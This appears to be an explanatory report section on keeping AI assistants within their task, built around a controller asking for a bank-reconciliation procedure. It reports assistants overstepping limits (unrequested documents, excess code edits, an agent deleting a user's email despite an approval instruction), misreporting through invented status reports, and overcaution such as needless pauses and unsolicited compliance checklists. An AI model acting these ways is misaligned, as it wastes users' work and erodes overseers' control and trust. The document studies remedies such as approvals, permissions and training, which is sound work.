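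A company preparing to list on a stock exchange may want the full set. Its officers will have to certify reports, and its management will eventually have to assess the controls, so someone has to describe them. The SEC notes that documentation also helps a company tell people which controls they are responsible for and monitor those controls. In *Second Line Ready*, Weaver recommends using AI to draft controls for new processes in a standard format, with an objective, a frequency, an owner and the evidence to keep, so that reviewers can edit instead of starting from scratch. If the controller would need 16 hours to write the four documents herself but only six to correct the assistant's versions, the assistant saves her ten hours.

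Even then, some of the documentation may be premature. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Significant Amendments to Filer Status and Disclosure Requirements* reports that the SEC's proposal would let newly listed companies put off the auditor's attestation for five years, regardless of their public float. Such a company would still need to describe its main controls for management's own assessment, but it could wait to build a test plan around what an auditor might want.

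Weaver also advises companies to treat everything AI produces as a draft, leave the final decision to a person, and keep a record of the prompts, drafts and reviewers' changes. For a control matrix, it would help to add a column showing whether each control is in use or planned, with a start date and a named person for the planned ones. The assistant can't fill in this column without asking. In the controller's matrix, the first three rows would be "in use", and she would have to mark each of the other five as "planned" or delete it. The quarterly form, if the company wanted one, would cover only the controls in use.

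## What keeps an assistant within its task?

The easiest remedy is a precise request, and experiments on code suggest that it solves part of the problem. Stronger remedies take the decision away from the assistant by having a person approve its plan or having software block the action. Developers can also train models to make smaller changes and ask better questions. Almost all the measurements are of code edits and actions, so the advice on unrequested documents is mostly untested.

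| Remedy | How it works | Best evidence | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise request | Tells the assistant what to deliver and what to leave alone | One extra clause cut excess code edits by a third | A minute of writing, and some foresight |
| Separate suggestions | Turn extra work into an offer | No direct test | Reading the list |
| Approval of plans and steps | A person decides before the work or action happens | Indirect | Waiting, and careless approval |
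| Limited permissions | The software blocks the action | Certain for whatever it blocks | Set-up, and some blocked work that was useful |
| Training | Changes what the model does by default | Experiments on code, and developers' own tests | Only developers can do it |

### Writing the request

A request can name the deliverable, its length, what must not change, and what to do with further ideas. The controller's original request was roughly this:

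> Write a one-page procedure for reconciling our bank account.

If her company is private, she could write this instead:

> Write a one-page procedure for our accountant to reconcile the bank account each month. We're a private company with one accountant, and I review his work. Keep the steps in the attached checklist in their current order. Send me only that page. If you think we need anything else, list up to three suggestions in your reply, one line each, and don't draft them.

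The most useful sentence is "Send me only that page", because it rules out documents she would never have thought to forbid. The description of the company leaves little reason to assume Sarbanes-Oxley applies. The limit of three suggestions keeps the assistant from sending 20 ideas in place of four documents.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explaining the larger task, who it is for and what they need from it, so that the model doesn't have to guess. An explanation alone can backfire. A controller who mentions that she is preparing for an audit gives the assistant a reason to write audit documents she didn't ask for, so she should state the limits of the task along with its purpose.

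Most requests don't need this much detail. OpenAI advises ordinary office users to start small and add rules only where they need them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

### What the developers' guides recommend

Anthropic and OpenAI, in their published advice for developers who build on their models, both treat excessive initiative as something to adjust. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* uses the term "agentic eagerness" for the balance between acting proactively and waiting for explicit guidance.

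According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary layers to code and build in flexibility nobody requested. The guide suggests instructing the model to make only changes that the user directly requested or that are clearly necessary, and not to add explanatory comments to code it didn't change.

Later models show related behavior. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add steps or apply its own view of what the task should be, and that the documents it saves are often longer than those of earlier models. Claude Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email that nobody requested or makes precautionary backup copies. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests telling the model to mention a better approach in one sentence and then do the task as asked. A considerate colleague would do much the same, and the instruction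 also discourages the model from quietly doing less.

Deleting an instruction is sometimes the best change. Opus 5 checks its own work without prompting, so an old instruction to add a final verification step makes it check too much. A standing instruction to "be comprehensive" could similarly lead an assistant to do too much when it works on office documents.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also addresses the problem of assistants doing too little. It says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question where they would have made an assumption, and may stop when the user expected it to continue. The guide therefore includes prompts that encourage the model to act. One of them also tells it not to add unsolicited warnings or "safety/compliance checklists" because of hypothetical risks, which is close to what happened in the controller's case. But a model that applied this instruction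 too broadly might also leave out the useful question of whether anyone else checks the bank statement.

Neither company's guides give a figure for how well the instructions on scope work. The best measurement comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that telling models to preserve the original code cut excess edits by about a third. Excess edits fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and by nearly half for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, one of the heaviest over-editors. The share of repairs that worked also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

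Those repairs were to short functions. Goel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Luo and colleagues, which found that asking for minimal changes barely helped in whole software projects, perhaps because "only what is necessary" is easy to interpret when one symbol is wrong but much harder when a new feature requires changes to ten files. The controller's page is more like the short functions because it is a small task with a clear boundary, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on documents.

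### Suggesting, asking and reporting

The assistant should put suggestions in its reply, not in the document. If it adds "consider quarterly certification" to the end of an accounting procedure, an accountant may read it as a step. A good suggestion also gives a reason, such as "You could add a list of who can use the online bank, because the procedure assumes only two people can."

The controller should then answer specifically, for example "do the second one", because a vague invitation to continue can restart the problem. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that coding agents that had recognised the work was complete resumed editing when users kept prompting them. They sometimes removed code they had added a few turns earlier, and GPT-5.4 reversed as many as 13 of its own additions in one project. So asking "can you improve it further?" is a poor way to find out whether a document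 is finished, because the assistant will probably find something to change.

A question helps only if the assistant asks it before crossing the boundary, and in AuthorizationBench assistants often asked too late. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests asking only if an ambiguity in the request would substantially change the result. For Fable 5, it suggests pausing for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or information that only the user has. Under either rule, the assistant should ask before writing a control-testing plan but not before choosing a heading.

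For office work, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* suggests telling the assistant to ask all its questions before it starts. Answering four questions at once is easier than being interrupted four times, although some questions arise only during the work.

OpenAI recommends a different order for GPT-6, in which the model first does the work that the user has already authorised and that makes the proposal concrete, then asks for approval last. This is sensible for an email, since the person needs to see the text before deciding whether to send it, but it is a bad way to handle documents the user didn't request. If the assistant drafts the control matrix before asking whether the controller wants one, it has already given her an extra document to read.

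Some additions are necessary, and the assistant should report each one. A note such as "I corrected the account number in step 3, which didn't match the bank statement" takes seconds to read and makes the change easy to reverse. The report has to be accurate. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5 to check each progress claim against the recorded results of its actions nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The same check could help keep a list of additions accurate. But the user reads the report only after the assistant has acted, so reporting can't replace asking permission to send an email or make a payment.

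### Approvals and permissions

Some products let a person approve a plan before the assistant does anything. Claude Code, for example, has a plan mode that lets the user edit the plan as well as accept it. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that planning adds overhead and suggests skipping it when a task is small and clear.

A plan would have suited the controller's request. If the assistant had listed "procedure, control matrix, test plan, certification form", she could have crossed out the last three in ten seconds. The software could then have blocked the assistant from saving any file that wasn't in the approved plan. But it couldn't have stopped the assistant from pasting the matrix into its reply or making the one permitted page too long.

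An assistant needs separate permission for consequential steps, even when the plan seems sensible. Anthropic suggests an instruction that lets the model edit local files freely but requires it to ask before it deletes something, does something hard to reverse, or does anything other people will see, such as sending a message.

An instruction like this still works only if the model follows it. For agents that handle payments, Anthropic also recommends text telling Claude never to release a payment itself, even if someone says they have approved it. The company concedes that this text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". An agent that must never pay should therefore have a tool that queues payments for a person to release, and no tool that can move money. Someone then has to release every payment, including the routine ones.

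Software can also answer the permission requests. Claude Code's auto mode uses classifiers, models that judge whether a proposed action is dangerous and contrary to what the user wanted. Anthropic calls it a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails. Auto mode interrupts the user less often, but a classifier that screens for dangerous actions will probably allow an unwanted control matrix.

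Companies also need to decide who may grant permission, and for how long. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a table for teams that use AI in cybersecurity. Each row covers one workflow and records how much autonomy the agent has, who answers for it and when the permission expires. A finance team could record that an agent may prepare supplier payments but not release them, that the controller answers for it and that the permission expires on 31 March. Without an expiry date, an agent may keep relying on a permission that no longer makes sense.

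Even a well-drafted permission may not cover a task that changes along the way. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) argues that an agent can pursue a legitimate goal through workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto proposes that the surrounding system should require fresh authorisation whenever the task changes materially, so that the agent's drive to finish doesn't determine whether it may proceed.

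For example, the controller asks why the March balance is off by $400, and the agent finds an unrecorded bank fee. That completes the task, so posting a journal entry to correct the balance is a new task, and under Soto's proposal the accounting software would block the entry until the controller authorised it. Someone has to define a material change in advance, but accounting offers some natural boundaries, such as those between reading records and altering them, or between drafting a message and sending it.

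Soto also distinguishes task-lineage failures (roughly, where one task grows out of another) from scope-identification failures, and argues that they need different controls. The journal entry looks like the first kind. The certification form looks more like the second, because the assistant probably thought from the start that a reconciliation procedure should include one. If so, reauthorisation would do little to prevent it, since the assistant never noticeably moved on to a new task. A clearer request or a plan would help more.

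### Training for restraint

Instructions and approvals have to work against the model's default tendencies. Goel and colleagues found that coding agents write most unneeded code (83%) while making the fix, and only about 4% while exploring or debugging. Deleting temporary files at the end would therefore remove very little of it, so the model has to write less of it in the first place.

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of teaching a model to stay within its task when repairing code. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good repairs, worked poorly on kinds of fault that weren't in the examples. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts, did better on these. The model trained this way repaired 78.2% of them with an excess of only 0.050, and its general coding ability didn't decline.

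*CROCODIL* (2026) similarly combines two scores, one that rewards edits that work and one that penalises large edits. Training a small model, Olmo3 7B, on both scores roughly halved the size of its edits, and the researchers report that better prompts couldn't achieve this. They also found that in 14 of 16 pairings, models made larger edits to another model's code than to their own. If something similar happens with prose, assistants will be least restrained with other people's documents, where restraint matters most. But the experiment covered only single functions in one programming language.

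Training this way would be harder for office documents. Although a program can test whether a small repair works, no program can tell whether a finance team needed a second document. Developers would need examples in which experienced people had marked what each request covered.

Models can also learn when to ask. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), developers mainly train them to answer questions, with little guidance on when a request needs clarifying. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) addresses this by rewarding a question according to how much the user's reply helps:

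reward = log (probability of the correct answer with the reply / probability without it)

A separate, unchanging model supplies the two probabilities. Suppose the reply to "Is your company listed?" raises the probability of the right document from 20% to 80%. The reward is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. If the reply to "Which font do you prefer?" raises the probability only from 80% to 84%, the reward is about 0.05. Training on this score should favour the first question. A second part of the method rewards the model being trained for choosing correctly between asking and answering.

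*SpeakRL* (2025) trains a model to ask better questions, using a language model to judge each one. It reports that training increased task success and shortened the dialogues, presumably because early questions prevented later corrections. However, these methods aim at correct answers and completed tasks, so a model could get much better at asking for a missing date and still never ask whether anyone wants a control matrix.

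The evidence from commercial models comes mainly from their developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of difficult business tasks, such as handling confidential data, OpenAI found that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often. Neither result includes a count of documents produced beyond what was asked. OpenAI also used the business test during training, so the improvement may be smaller on tasks the company didn't anticipate.

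Businesses that build on a model can also undo some of its restraint. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6 includes the instruction to "bias towards action", and a product that uses it may behave quite differently from the model OpenAI tested.

### Why more rules and questions may not help

Users can't foresee every boundary. The controller probably wouldn't have thought to write "no quarterly certification form". She can prevent much of this problem by naming what she does want, since "only that page" excludes every other document. This doesn't work as well for actions. An agent that needs to look through her files might open the payroll folder, and she can't list every folder it should avoid. The product should therefore start with narrow permissions for actions and let her widen them.

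Models also break explicit instructions. Summer Yue had told OpenClaw to wait for her approval before it touched her email, and the same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction appears to have been lost when the agent condensed her much larger real inbox to fit its working memory. That explanation isn't certain, because when she asked afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. Either way, permission to read email but not delete it would have protected her inbox, while repeating the instruction might not have.

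A third objection is that restrictions can suppress useful work. Anthropic warns that if users tell Opus 5 to report only serious problems in code, it may take this literally and report fewer problems. A lawyer who told her assistant to "just fix the clause and say nothing else" might never hear about a problem with the liability cap. A scoped request should therefore leave room for a few suggestions.

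Long lists of rules may also be unnecessary for newer models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models without measurable loss on its coding tests. This is good evidence that many of the instructions weren't helping the model write working code. It is weaker evidence about whether they helped keep the model within its task, because a solution with unnecessary additions can still get full marks on a coding test.

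The most serious objection to asking is that people stop reading the questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller's assistant asks permission for every step. Every overreach produces a request, but she is so tired of them that she notices only 40% of the bad ones. If the assistant asks only about consequential steps, perhaps 70% of overreaches produce a request, but she reads those carefully and notices 90%:

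every step: 1.0 × 0.4 = 40% caught

consequential steps only: 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% caught

In this example, she catches more bad requests when the assistant asks less often. The result would reverse if she stayed alert enough to notice more than 63% of them when the assistant asked about everything. A company could measure how many bad requests its staff notice by inserting a few harmless test requests that they should refuse.

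There doesn't seem to be a survey of how often people want an assistant to ask before acting. The closest evidence suggests it depends on the task. The students who used OpenClaw strongly wanted it to ask before emailing a professor but cared much less about the other tasks, and experienced users rated unnecessary confirmation as one of the milder failures. Both companies still offer prompts to reduce needless pauses, which suggests that enough customers find the pauses annoying. If an assistant asks about everything, people may also switch off its questions, including the one about the payment.

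### Choosing a remedy

A clear request is enough for a low-stakes draft, such as an invitation to a team lunch. The user can specify the length and ask for no extras, and can quickly delete a seating chart if the assistant adds one anyway. Reviewing the assistant's plan before it starts would take longer than reading the draft.

A shared document needs more protection, because other people may rely on text that the person in charge hasn't noticed. Before editing a budget workbook that five departments use, the assistant should list the tabs it intends to change. It should work in a copy or mark its changes, report every addition, and put its suggestions in the covering message. This takes the owner a few minutes, much less time than five departments would spend finding out why a formula had changed.

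For a regulated record, such as a listed company's accounts, the software should enforce the limits. The assistant can read the records and prepare an entry, but a named person should approve it before it reaches the ledger. Moving from explaining a difference to correcting it should require new authorisation. A useful precaution from Anthropic's suggested rules for financial records is to keep the figures supported by the documents on file in the main version of a report and put any unsupported change in a separate, labelled what-if. If the controller's company is listed, the quarterly certification form should have similar limits. The assistant can draft it if she asks, but only a manager who has checked the controls should be able to sign it.
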